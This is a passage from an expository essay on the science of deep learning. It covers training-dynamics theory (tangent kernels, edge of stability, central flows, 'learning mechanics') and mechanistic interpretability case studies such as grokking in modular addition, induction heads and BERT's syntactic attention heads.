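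The small model can behave this way without being wide. Suppose we subtract the starting output from a × b × x, so that the model's output begins at zero, and train the model to return 1 for an input of 1. If a and b start at 10, they only need to move to about 10.05, and K for that input goes from 200 to 202. If they start at 0.1, they have to move to about 1.005, and K grows about a hundredfold.

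When K is fixed, training a network is mathematically the same as fitting a linear regression, which statisticians have long understood. Theorists can calculate the whole training trajectory and the final function. Domingos's comparison with kernel machines is right in this case, though it is doubtful for ordinary networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that these calculations can also predict quite accurately how well such models do on new data.

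In the tangent-kernel limit, a network's features, meaning the properties of the input that its hidden neurons respond to, are almost exactly the same after training as before it, when the parameters were random. The network learns only how to combine these existing features. The theory therefore cannot explain how neurons in an image classifier come to respond to edges or faces, and it often leads theorists to overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

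Simon and colleagues illustrate the difference between "rich" and "lazy" training with an experiment first done by Chizat and others in 2019. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the larger network's output by 0.1 leads to rich training, in which its neurons have to grow, and they turn towards the directions of the three neurons they are imitating. Multiplying the output by 30 leads to lazy training, in which the neurons barely move but the loss still falls.

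Theorists later found another way of scaling infinitely wide networks that lets features change, so width alone does not freeze them. The frozen version may still describe fine-tuning, when developers train a finished model a little further on new data. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during this stage. This is plausible, since features that are already good need less change, but it does not explain how the model learned them in the first place.

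### Training at the edge of stability

The curvature of the loss also stays fixed in the tangent-kernel limit. In ordinary networks it changes a lot, and researchers studying this change found that training usually violates a condition that the standard guarantee for gradient descent depends on.

The sharpness, S, is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Suppose the loss is a bowl, ½Sx², with its lowest point at zero. Each update with learning rate η then multiplies x by 1 − ηS. If S is 20 and η is 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so x overshoots to the other side but gets closer to zero each time. If η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and x swings further away with every step. The boundary between the two cases is S = 2/η.

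In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of many kinds of network during training with full-batch gradient descent. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, then stayed at or just above that value for most of the rest of training, although one would expect successful training to keep it below 2/η. Meanwhile, the loss went up and down from one update to the next but kept falling over longer periods.

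Lowering the learning rate partway through a run raised the limit from 200 to 300, and the sharpness immediately began climbing again and stopped near the new limit. This is good evidence that the learning rate had been holding the sharpness down. Very small learning rates can keep a network below the limit throughout, but training takes much longer. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200 when nothing restrained it.

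Cohen and colleagues could not say in 2021 why training didn't simply blow up. An answer came from calculating the slopes of the loss more precisely than theorists usually do. Suppose the parameters are swinging back and forth around a point w̄ along the sharpest direction, u, and are currently a distance x from it. The gradient is then roughly

∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary downhill slope. The second drives the swinging, and it averages out because x is positive about as often as it is negative. The third does not, because x² is never negative. ∇S points in the direction in which sharpness rises fastest, and updates move against the gradient, so this term pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness, and pushes harder when the swings are bigger. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the swings die down.

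The model a × b × x does something similar. Small steps took it to a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, where the sharpness, a² + b², is about 4.5. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, so training can't settle there. Starting from a = 2 and b = 0, it goes to (2, 1), overshoots back to (1.5, 0), then goes to (1.5, 0.75) and settles near (1.46, 0.68), where the sharpness is about 2.6. The large steps break the rule that a² − b² stays constant and take the model to a flatter point.

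But 2.6 is well below the limit of 4, whereas real networks end up close to their limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that other well-understood problems have this gap too. They constructed a simple function without the gap and proved that, for a large range of starting points, training on it ends with the sharpness just under 2/η. The proof explains why this happens for their function, but it does not cover neural networks.

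### Replacing the swings with an average

The swings themselves are hard to predict. When a network is swinging in several directions at once, they affect one another and are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, decided not to predict them individually. They derived an equation for the smooth path through the middle, which they call a central flow. For swings in one direction it is

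dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Without the second term, this would be gradient flow, the usual smooth approximation to gradient descent with tiny steps. Cohen and colleagues find σ² without following individual swings. Because the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, the push towards flatter regions must exactly cancel the tendency of the sharpness to rise, and only one value of σ² makes this happen.

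They tested this on six types of network, including image classifiers and the transformers used for language, with two loss functions. In one detailed example, a transformer trained on photographs, the real parameters stayed close to the central flow after the sharpness reached the limit, while their distance from ordinary gradient flow kept growing. The predicted size of the swings also matched the measured size. Across the networks, the central flow predicted the smoothed loss curve well, though less well at large learning rates.

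This is much stronger evidence than a formula that reproduces the general shape of a curve, because the prediction is numerical, applies to networks that nobody simplified for the purpose, and covers the parameters as well as the loss. The details of the swings matter very little in the long run, because only their average size affects the path the parameters take. Stein and Raidl recommended looking for coarse quantities like this average.

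The central flow also helps to explain RMSProp, a method closely related to Adam that gives each parameter its own step size. When Cohen and colleagues ran RMSProp's central flow without the push towards flatter regions, the network moved into sharper and sharper regions, had to take smaller steps, and learned more slowly. RMSProp therefore learns quickly partly because it moves towards regions where it can take large steps, although this behaviour is not explicitly written into the algorithm.

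Cohen and colleagues derived this account with informal arguments, so its support comes from the experiments. They assume that the sharpness stays near 2/η because they observed it, and they do not know why the sharpness rises in the first place. They used small networks and full batches, whereas developers train large models on small batches, for which no equivalent theory exists yet. The flow also takes a lot of computation, mostly to re-estimate the directions in which the loss curves most and how that curvature changes as the parameters move. Cohen and colleagues offer the flow as a tool for understanding training, not as a practical way to train.

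### The case for a "learning mechanics"

Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that results like these are early pieces of a scientific theory, which they propose to call "learning mechanics". The group includes Cohen and Arthur Jacot, one of the originators of the tangent kernel. They accept that theory still plays little part in how people train networks day to day. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of information, since researchers know the exact rule by which a network changes and can measure anything they like during training.

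They offer five lines of evidence. The first is that some simplified networks, such as deep linear ones, can be solved exactly. The second is that very large networks become simpler in ways that also help explain smaller ones. The third is that some overall measurements follow simple laws. Examples are the sharpness at the edge of stability and the loss, which scaling laws relate to a model's size and data.

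The fourth line of research concerns the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Theorists can increasingly work out what each setting does on its own. For example, the best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider. Work on the infinite-width limit led to μP, a way of scaling networks that keeps the best learning rate nearly constant, so developers can tune it on a small model and use it for a large one.

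The last line of evidence is that different networks often learn similar things. Several image generators with different architectures produce almost identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Simon and colleagues reason that if the details of the architecture matter so little, a simple explanation probably applies to all of these networks. They acknowledge that how similar two networks look inside depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

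They also set out seven criteria for the theory they want. It should start from the basic facts of training, make quantitative claims, and make predictions that experiments can check. It should cover the training process, the network's internal representations and its final parameters together. It should also be simple enough to give insight, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it stops working. No existing theory comes close to meeting all seven. The theory of deep linear networks is simple and starts from basic facts, but it covers very little of what real networks do. Central flows make accurate predictions about real networks, but only about how the networks' parameters change during training.

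Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, and the name is meant to reflect this. They compare mechanistic interpretability, the search for working parts inside trained networks, to biology. In this analogy, studying a model's abilities and personality from the outside would be psychology. They expect the fields to help each other. Interpretability researchers find things that need explaining, and theorists can try to explain how those things form during training and check whether the assumptions behind interpretability research are sound.

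Lillicrap and Kording objected that a network is not like a gas, and doubted that any compact description could perform the network's task. Simon and colleagues answer part of this objection by seeking laws for averages and other overall quantities, rather than promising such a description. These laws can exist even if the network's knowledge can't be summarized.

### What the critics say

*Quick paper review*, a sympathetic but skeptical post on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, argues that Simon and colleagues make a better case that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. According to the post, most of the work so far has explained facts that experimenters already knew, and the main practical success is μP, which people could have found by experiment or with a simple toy model. The post also reports that engineers who train large language models have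 not found the theory useful, though this claim rests on private conversations.

The complaint about known facts is fair for much of the field, but less so for central flows. Researchers already knew that the sharpness levels off, but they could not calculate the path a network would take afterwards. The point about μP is also weaker than it looks. In a reply under the post, the reviewer says that many of its rules can be derived from a simple multi-layer linear network. Simon and colleagues count that network among the solvable models in learning mechanics, so the derivation would be a success for their approach.

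Other critics think the theorists are studying the wrong thing. A commenter on *Quick paper review* argues that sophisticated theory has had so much trouble with the best language models because most of the relevant complexity is in the data. The reviewer replies that the training process must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asks why there has to be an adequate explanation at all. Experiments in 2016 had already shown that networks can fit random labels, from which there is nothing general to learn. So a theory of why networks do well on new examples must account for the data they learn from. Simon and colleagues agree that they need a theory of data and list it among their open problems.

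*Thoughts on learning mechanics* is by a researcher who works in the area and likes the programme, but finds none of the existing theories of data satisfying. They think the closest is a line of work that assumes only a few directions in the data matter. They are fairly confident about what optimisers such as Adam do to the sharpness, but do not see how this relates to why networks cope with new examples. Many people have suggested that flatter solutions work better on new data, but the researcher is suspicious of this and guesses that flatness is a stand-in for some deeper property.

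### Predicting the loss without knowing the algorithm

The most relevant objection in *Quick paper review* is that learning mechanics offers no hope of identifying the algorithm a particular network has learned. Even an exact theory of the loss can fail to identify it. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, one can rotate the hidden layer in any way, mixing its neurons together, without changing any learning curve. A neuron that responded to a single pattern might now respond to a blend of ten. This makes no difference to the output of a linear network, but it means that someone who knows the whole loss curve still doesn't know what any hidden neuron does.

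The loss may not even determine what a nonlinear network does. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers had nearly the same accuracy but disagreed on about a tenth of the test images. In the experiment with 200 neurons, the loss fell both when the neurons changed and when they hardly did. A theory could predict the loss perfectly in all these cases without distinguishing between the networks.

Central flows suggest that a more detailed theory would not solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues trained some of their networks to sort sequences, and their equation follows the parameters as well as the loss. There are many ways to sort a list, such as repeatedly picking out the smallest item or merging shorter lists that are already in order. The central flow does not show which of these methods, if any, a network uses. Even a perfect prediction of the network's parameters would only give researchers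 the same unreadable numbers they could get by training it.

The reviewer's "no hope" is still slightly too strong. Simon and colleagues cite mathematical work on the procedures that small networks learn for modular arithmetic, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. But they also credit interpretability researchers with prompting this work by finding structure inside trained networks, which gave the theorists a particular mechanism to explain.

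## Mechanistic explanation of a trained network

The theorists got that mechanism from researchers who had started with a trained network and worked out what its parts do. Biologists have long explained cells and organs this way, and philosophers of science defined this kind of explanation well before anyone applied it to neural networks.

### Parts, activities and organisation

In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver described a mechanism as a set of parts ("entities") and the things those parts do ("activities"), organised so that they produce some phenomenon. For example, someone explaining how the heart pumps blood would name the chambers and valves, say that the chambers contract and the valves open and shut, and give the order of these events.

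Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies this account to networks using three steps from the philosophy of biology. Decomposition means breaking a behaviour into smaller jobs. Localisation means finding the part that does each job. Recomposition, which is optional, means building a working model from what one has learned. An explanation can stop at components that people in the field find unproblematic, just as an explanation of the heart doesn't need to include quarks.

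Choosing the parts of a network is difficult. The architecture already divides it into layers and neurons, but Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that the useful parts are often circuits, groups of connected neurons that develop a function during training without anyone planning it. Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in the image classifier InceptionV1. It spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters. Chris Olah and colleagues found that its first neurons respond to short edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then into curves.

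Olah's team considered that the neurons might recognise particular curved objects instead of curves in general. They tested this with artificial images and found that the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. A member of the team then used the explanation to set the parameters of a new circuit by hand, and the new circuit responded to images much as the original did. Kästner and Crook call this a severe test, because a wrong explanation would probably have failed it. The new circuit is also a small success by the standard proposed in *AI as a science*, that researchers show they understand a trained system by writing part of it themselves.

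A complete list of a network's operations gives every output exactly, but it doesn't group the operations into parts with functions, or show which ones detect a curve and which contribute nothing. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theories of training when they say that a map with all the detail of the world would be as big as the world and of little use.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four standards for a mechanistic explanation. The explanation should be about the model itself (model-level), refer to real things inside it (ontic), trace how each step causes the next (causal-mechanistic), and make claims that evidence could refute (falsifiable).

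They also distinguish two ways an explanation can fit a model. It is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's own, layer by layer. If one child knows 7 × 8 by heart and another adds up seven eights, both will say 56, but an explanation of how the first got there would be wrong about the second.

### A network that adds on a clock face

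In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained an entire small network. Its task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

The network was a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons and roughly 226,000 parameters. Every update used the whole training set. The network soon answered all the training examples correctly, but it did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

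The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network treats numbers as points spaced evenly around a clock face. The network turns each of the two inputs into an angle, adds the angles and finds the number at the resulting position. Going past the top of the clock has the same effect as taking the remainder.

The steps are easier to follow on a clock with only five numbers, where each is 72° from the next. The number 3 is at 216° and the number 4 is at 288°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are −0.81 and −0.59 for 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for 4. It can then add the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

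cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The results are −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°, which is where the number 2 sits. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate c a score:

score for c = cos(2π(a + b − c)/5)

With a = 3 and b = 4, the scores for c = 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The highest score is for c = 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

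On a clock with 113 numbers, neighbouring positions are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer can score almost as well as the right one. The network solves this problem by using several clocks that arrange the numbers differently. On a clock with frequency k, going up by one number moves the hand k/113 of the way round. The main network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, but with frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Only the right answer scores 1 on every clock, so it gets the highest total.

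Each step happens in an identifiable part of the network. The embedding, a table that turns each input number into a list of 128 values, supplies the sines and cosines. The identities require multiplying a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the input, can do this because the inputs determine how strongly a head copies information. Two of the four heads do some of this multiplication, and the other two mainly strengthen the signals. The neurons complete the sums, and the last step computes the scores.

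### Evidence from removing parts

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the parameters. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent in the embedding, and the rest of the network made significant use of five. A formula with a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in each of 433 neurons. These patterns are strong evidence that the network uses them, but they don't show what happens when they are removed.

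The researchers tested their explanation by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. When they replaced the outputs of the 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and the accuracy stayed the same. The loss rose a lot when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's final scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except those five.

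They also tested the ten combinations of neuron values that carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

This evidence is among the strongest for any mechanism in a trained network, because the tests show both that the proposed parts are enough and that the network fails without them. The explanation is still an approximation, since the sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores. Most of the remainder seems unnecessary, because the network does slightly better without it.

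Four more networks, trained with different seeds, also used the clock algorithm, each with its own set of three or four frequencies. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism for the same task.

### Three phases of training

Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track what happened during training, using two altered versions of the loss. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five key frequencies in the scores, to see how well the clocks worked by themselves. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and tested what was left on the training examples. Removing a few frequencies should barely affect a network that answers from memory, but a network that relies on the clocks should do much worse.

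During the first 1,400 epochs, the ordinary training loss and the excluded loss both fell as the network memorised its examples, while the restricted loss stayed high. From then until epoch 9,400, the ordinary training and test losses hardly moved, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall because the network was gradually switching from memory to the clocks. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, the network got rid of what it had memorised, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

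The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process. Nanda and colleagues attribute the process to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each update. The clocks solve the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours them. New training runs support this explanation. Networks with less weight decay took much longer to grok, and those without it or some similar pressure did not grok at all.

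*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the study to show that mechanistic research can help explain how networks learn as well as how they work afterwards. But the researchers had to understand the finished network first, because the altered losses depend on the five key frequencies, which they had identified in the final parameters. They mention a version that tries all 56 frequencies, so it doesn't require knowing in advance which ones a network will use. It still requires knowing that frequencies matter, which nobody would learn from a loss curve.

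The phases also show why matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain it. The network answered the training examples correctly at both epoch 1,400 and epoch 14,000, but it had memorised them at first and was adding angles later.

The analysis took a lot of manual work, and the two altered losses are specific to this task. Nanda and colleagues could not have used them to predict when the sudden improvement would come.

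### Looking in the wrong units

Multiplication with remainders was harder to explain. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) proposed two new measures of progress for arithmetic with remainders, one that worked well for addition and one that worked well for multiplication. Networks that had learned to multiply seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested that their algorithm was messier.

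*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mess to the researchers' choice of frequencies, which suited addition. Multiplying powers of a number amounts to adding their exponents. With remainders modulo 5, the powers of 2 run 1, 2, 4, 3 and then repeat, so the exponents of 1, 2, 4 and 3 are 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 2 by 4, one can add their exponents, 1 and 2, to get 3, which is the exponent of the number 3, and 8 does leave a remainder of 3. When the researchers sorted the numbers by exponent, they found that the network again used only a few frequencies and that its algorithm was the clock with one extra step.

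Researchers who find no mechanism may therefore be describing the network in the wrong terms. Nobody knows in general what the right terms are, and in both arithmetic cases researchers could draw on already well-understood mathematics.

### When thousands of explanations fit

Several different mechanisms proposed for the same network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned to report whether exactly one of two switches was on. There are several logical ways to do this, such as checking that at least one switch is on and that they are not both on, or checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

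Interpretability researchers usually start either from the network or from a guess about its algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with everything else removed. On average, there were about 536 ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they looked for neurons that acted like the algorithm's steps, even after changes to those neurons' values. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. Together, the two searches produced more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

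Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations from the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. This is probably partly because the task is so easy. Two switches have only four settings, so a neuron needs to behave like a gate in just four cases (with a little noise added), while the clocks have to work for 12,769 pairs. Training on up to four tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, so varied inputs are not enough to solve the problem.

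Some of these rival explanations could be true at the same time. If two circuits can each do the job alone, the network may contain both. It is harder to accept two different algorithms as explanations of the same network. Further experiments might rule one out, because the usual test for a circuit shows only whether it is sufficient by itself. Nanda and colleagues also checked that their network failed without its key frequencies. This is a stricter test, but they did not prove that no other explanation would pass it.

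Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. A non-unique explanation would be enough for pragmatic understanding in Lenhard's sense, but it would not satisfy Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who argue that every model has one ideal explanation, which researchers' explanations should match step by step. Their requirement would exclude many of the rival explanations, but not the complete list of operations, which matches every step. So an explanation has to be judged on its simplicity as well as its accuracy, even if we don't insist that all understanding is compact.

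### Testing a mechanism with a proof

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, discusses a way to measure an explanation's simplicity and faithfulness together. Researchers use the explanation to write a proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A simple explanation should make the proof short, and a faithful one should bring the guaranteed accuracy close to the network's actual accuracy.

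In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63. The attention head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as the integer just below it, so the largest usually gets most of the weight. The head then copies what it attends to into the answer.

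Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves how accurate it is without explaining how it works. Gross and colleagues compared this proof with proofs that use parts of the network's mechanism. The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with the amount of computation rounded to a power of two.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism, every input checked | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
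| The network's three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The whole mechanism | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The whole mechanism, with cruder error estimates | about 2 million | 0.0003% |

Knowing that the network has three separate paths, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters, makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. So knowing the mechanism does shorten the proof, at least in this case. Using the whole mechanism makes the proof another 16 times shorter, but the guaranteed accuracy falls to 70%, although the networks are almost always right. The last row shows that a short proof can also guarantee practically nothing.

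The guarantee falls because the mechanism doesn't describe everything in the network, and a proof has to cover the worst case for whatever is left. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 points and ten parts of the network each have an unexplained error of up to 0.1. The errors may mostly cancel in practice, but the proof must cover the case where all ten count against the right answer and total 1 point, which is more than its lead. Gross and colleagues call this their main obstacle. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up, and the problem would be worse in networks with more layers.

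Rejecting every explanation that cannot support a good proof would be too strict. An engineer might correctly understand how these networks find the largest number and still be unable to prove that they do so more than 70% of the time. But a proof gives a definite measure of how much behaviour an explanation has recovered, which is hard to get from a description in words. Proofs of the same length also generally gave better guarantees when the explanation was more accurate, that is, in networks where attention depended more purely on the size of the numbers.

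### How far this reaches in language models

Nobody has explained a whole large language model the way Nanda and colleagues explained their adder. The most ambitious recent method, the attribution graph, explains a model's response to one prompt at a time. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic train a more readable component to imitate the model's neurons, then replace the neurons with it to make a "replacement model". For a given prompt, they trace how the features in this replacement model affect one another and the output, and draw the result as a graph.

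The graph therefore describes the replacement directly and the original model only to the extent that the two work alike. The researchers have tools for checking how similar they are. In 2025, they reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that their published examples were successes. They judged for themselves which graphs were satisfying, and said the proportion was hard to measure precisely. Each graph also covers only one prompt, whereas the clock algorithm covers every pair of numbers.

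Cammarata's labels cover neurons across the whole of Qwen3-32B. If the labels prove accurate, they will identify many of what Machamer, Darden and Craver call the entities of a mechanism, but not how those entities are organised.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of mechanistic interpretability research had produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They think that a huge model may have no mechanistic explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and would rather start from large-scale patterns in a model's internal activity. Their first point fairly describes progress on whole models. Their point about the length of explanations is less certain, since Olah's team described in a few sentences the algorithm that the curve detector's 50,000 parameters carry out.

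The alternative they favour is also closer to mechanistic research than they suggest. Representation engineering, one version of it, looks for high-level concepts inside a trained model. Its inventors present it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but Kästner and Crook include it in the field because they define the field broadly as the study of how a system's parts work together. Finding a concept and learning to strengthen or weaken it gives people some control over the model, but doesn't explain how the rest of the model uses the concept, so it reveals at most part of a mechanism.

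Kästner and Crook defend the search for mechanisms even though it takes more time and labour than other methods. They point to the image model CLIP, which would identify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this mistake. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to pictures and to written words. This finding explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict, even without a complete account of CLIP.

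Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more ambitious, but they acknowledge that their programme rests on a conjecture, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Without it, they consider the programme intractable. The small networks give the conjecture some support. Attribution graphs fail for some prompts, but this does not refute the conjecture, because the networks that multiply also looked unreadable until someone reordered their numbers.

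## Following an ability from checkpoint to checkpoint

From the last checkpoint alone, there would be no reason to suspect that Nanda and colleagues' adding network had once relied on memorization. Some researchers therefore study a series of checkpoints. They measure what the model can do at each one, look for changes in its internal structure, and divide the training run into stages.

### Parts that have lost their purpose

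Naomi Saphra, then at New York University, argued for this approach in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. The title is her name for the habit of examining only a model's final state. She thinks researchers who ignore training can make the same kind of mistake about a network that Europeans made for centuries about birds that fed cuckoo chicks in their nests. They thought the bird was being a good host, but it looked more like a dupe once Darwin had studied how such behaviour evolved.

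She lists several ways a structure's history might matter. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may depend on something that formed earlier, as a complex eye depends on cells that sense light. It may have competed with another structure, as an animal with a strong sense of smell may lose some of its sight. Or it may be a side effect of training and never have done anything useful.

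Søgaard's point that a network's history does not affect its inference-opacity seems to contradict this. If two networks are identical, a part that is useless in one is also useless in the other, even if it was once useful in only one of them.

Søgaard is right about this, but most of Saphra's argument still holds because it is about evidence. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to a signal and a later part subtracts 5. Removing the first part makes the result wrong by 5, so a researcher might conclude that the part is essential, although the pair contributes nothing. Removing both parts of the finished network would reveal this, but only if the researcher thought to try that pair. Earlier checkpoints might show that the first part was once useful and that the second formed later to cancel it. They would also help to explain why the pair exists, which the final parameters cannot.

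In a case Saphra describes from her own work, her co-authors found that text classifiers trained with different seeds fell into clusters, and that a model's cluster predicted how it would handle new kinds of example. They suspected that training had trapped the models in different regions of low loss. But one cluster might have consisted of slower models that would have joined the other with more training. The team looked at several checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, though some other models moved to the better cluster.

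Saphra doesn't think every explanation needs a history, since people knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution. She also grants that causal claims require interventions, just as biologists studying antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics.

Researchers who explain a stage of training usually make three claims: that a structure appeared when an ability did, that the structure caused the ability, and that something made the structure form at that time. Checkpoints from a single run can support the first claim. Researchers generally have to change something and train the network again to support the other two.

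### Learning to use what came before

The best-known stage in the training of language models is a short period in which they become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. This ability, called in-context learning, requires no change to the model's parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) measured it by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a text with the loss on the 500th.

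They followed 34 transformers through training and compared the loss near the start of a text with the loss late in it. In models with more than one layer, the difference was below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training and had reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as near the start. The difference then stayed at about 0.4 for the rest of training in both small and large models. In the large models, the rise came only 1–2% of the way through training.

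Induction heads formed in the same period. These attention heads continue a pattern from earlier in the text. They rely on a head in an earlier layer, which adds to each token some information about the token before it. If "Mrs Dursley" has appeared and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head attends to "Dursley", the token that followed "Mrs" earlier, and makes it a more likely prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues could test for it with repeated sequences of random tokens.

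They also tried the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. After the change, a model was much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". A general improvement in reading is unlikely to have produced that mistake, so it is good evidence that pattern copying caused the change.

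The timing is weaker evidence. Olsson and colleagues had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. Both changes might also have had a common cause. For instance, the models might have learned around then to pass information from one layer to the next, which would help with induction heads and much else.

The researchers therefore changed the architecture. A normal one-layer model cannot form induction heads, because the two heads have to work one after the other, and such models never showed the improvement either. A head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier token. In the altered models, each key could include some of the previous token's key:

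new key = s × own key + (1 − s) × previous token's key

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns in training. A single head can then find the token that came after "Mrs". If induction heads cause the improvement, one-layer models should now show it and deeper models might show it earlier than before, and both happened.

Olsson and colleagues also removed attention heads from trained models. Small attention-only models lost almost all their in-context learning without their induction heads, so these models clearly rely on those heads. The altered architecture is evidence about how the ability forms, since the ability came sooner when the heads were easier to build. Neither experiment is conclusive for large models, because the team had no removal results for its full-scale models and the blended keys made less difference to the larger ones. The blended keys might also have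 helped the models in other ways.

### Suppressing a structure during training

BERT learns by guessing hidden words, and some of its attention heads come to specialise in grammar. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might look from "nests" to "ugly" and another from "nests" to "builds". Researchers knew that removing such heads from a trained model did more harm than removing others. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) doubted that this was enough to show that the heads matter. As Saphra, one of the paper's authors, argues, a network may fail without a part simply because it is brittle.

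The researchers trained BERT with three different seeds. To measure the structure, they used the model's attention to guess which word each word in newspaper text depended on, and compared the guesses with the correct grammatical analysis. To measure the ability, they used BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a similar ungrammatical one. In every run, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 updates. The specialised heads appeared as the fall began, and the BLiMP score started to climb shortly afterwards.

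This order suggests that the heads made the ability possible. But across seeds, models with more of this structure were not better at grammar, so Chen and colleagues needed to intervene. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises this attention during training and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 updates. GLUE is a set of language tasks on which the researchers trained each model a little further.

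| Attention between linked words | Ordinary loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 updates | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

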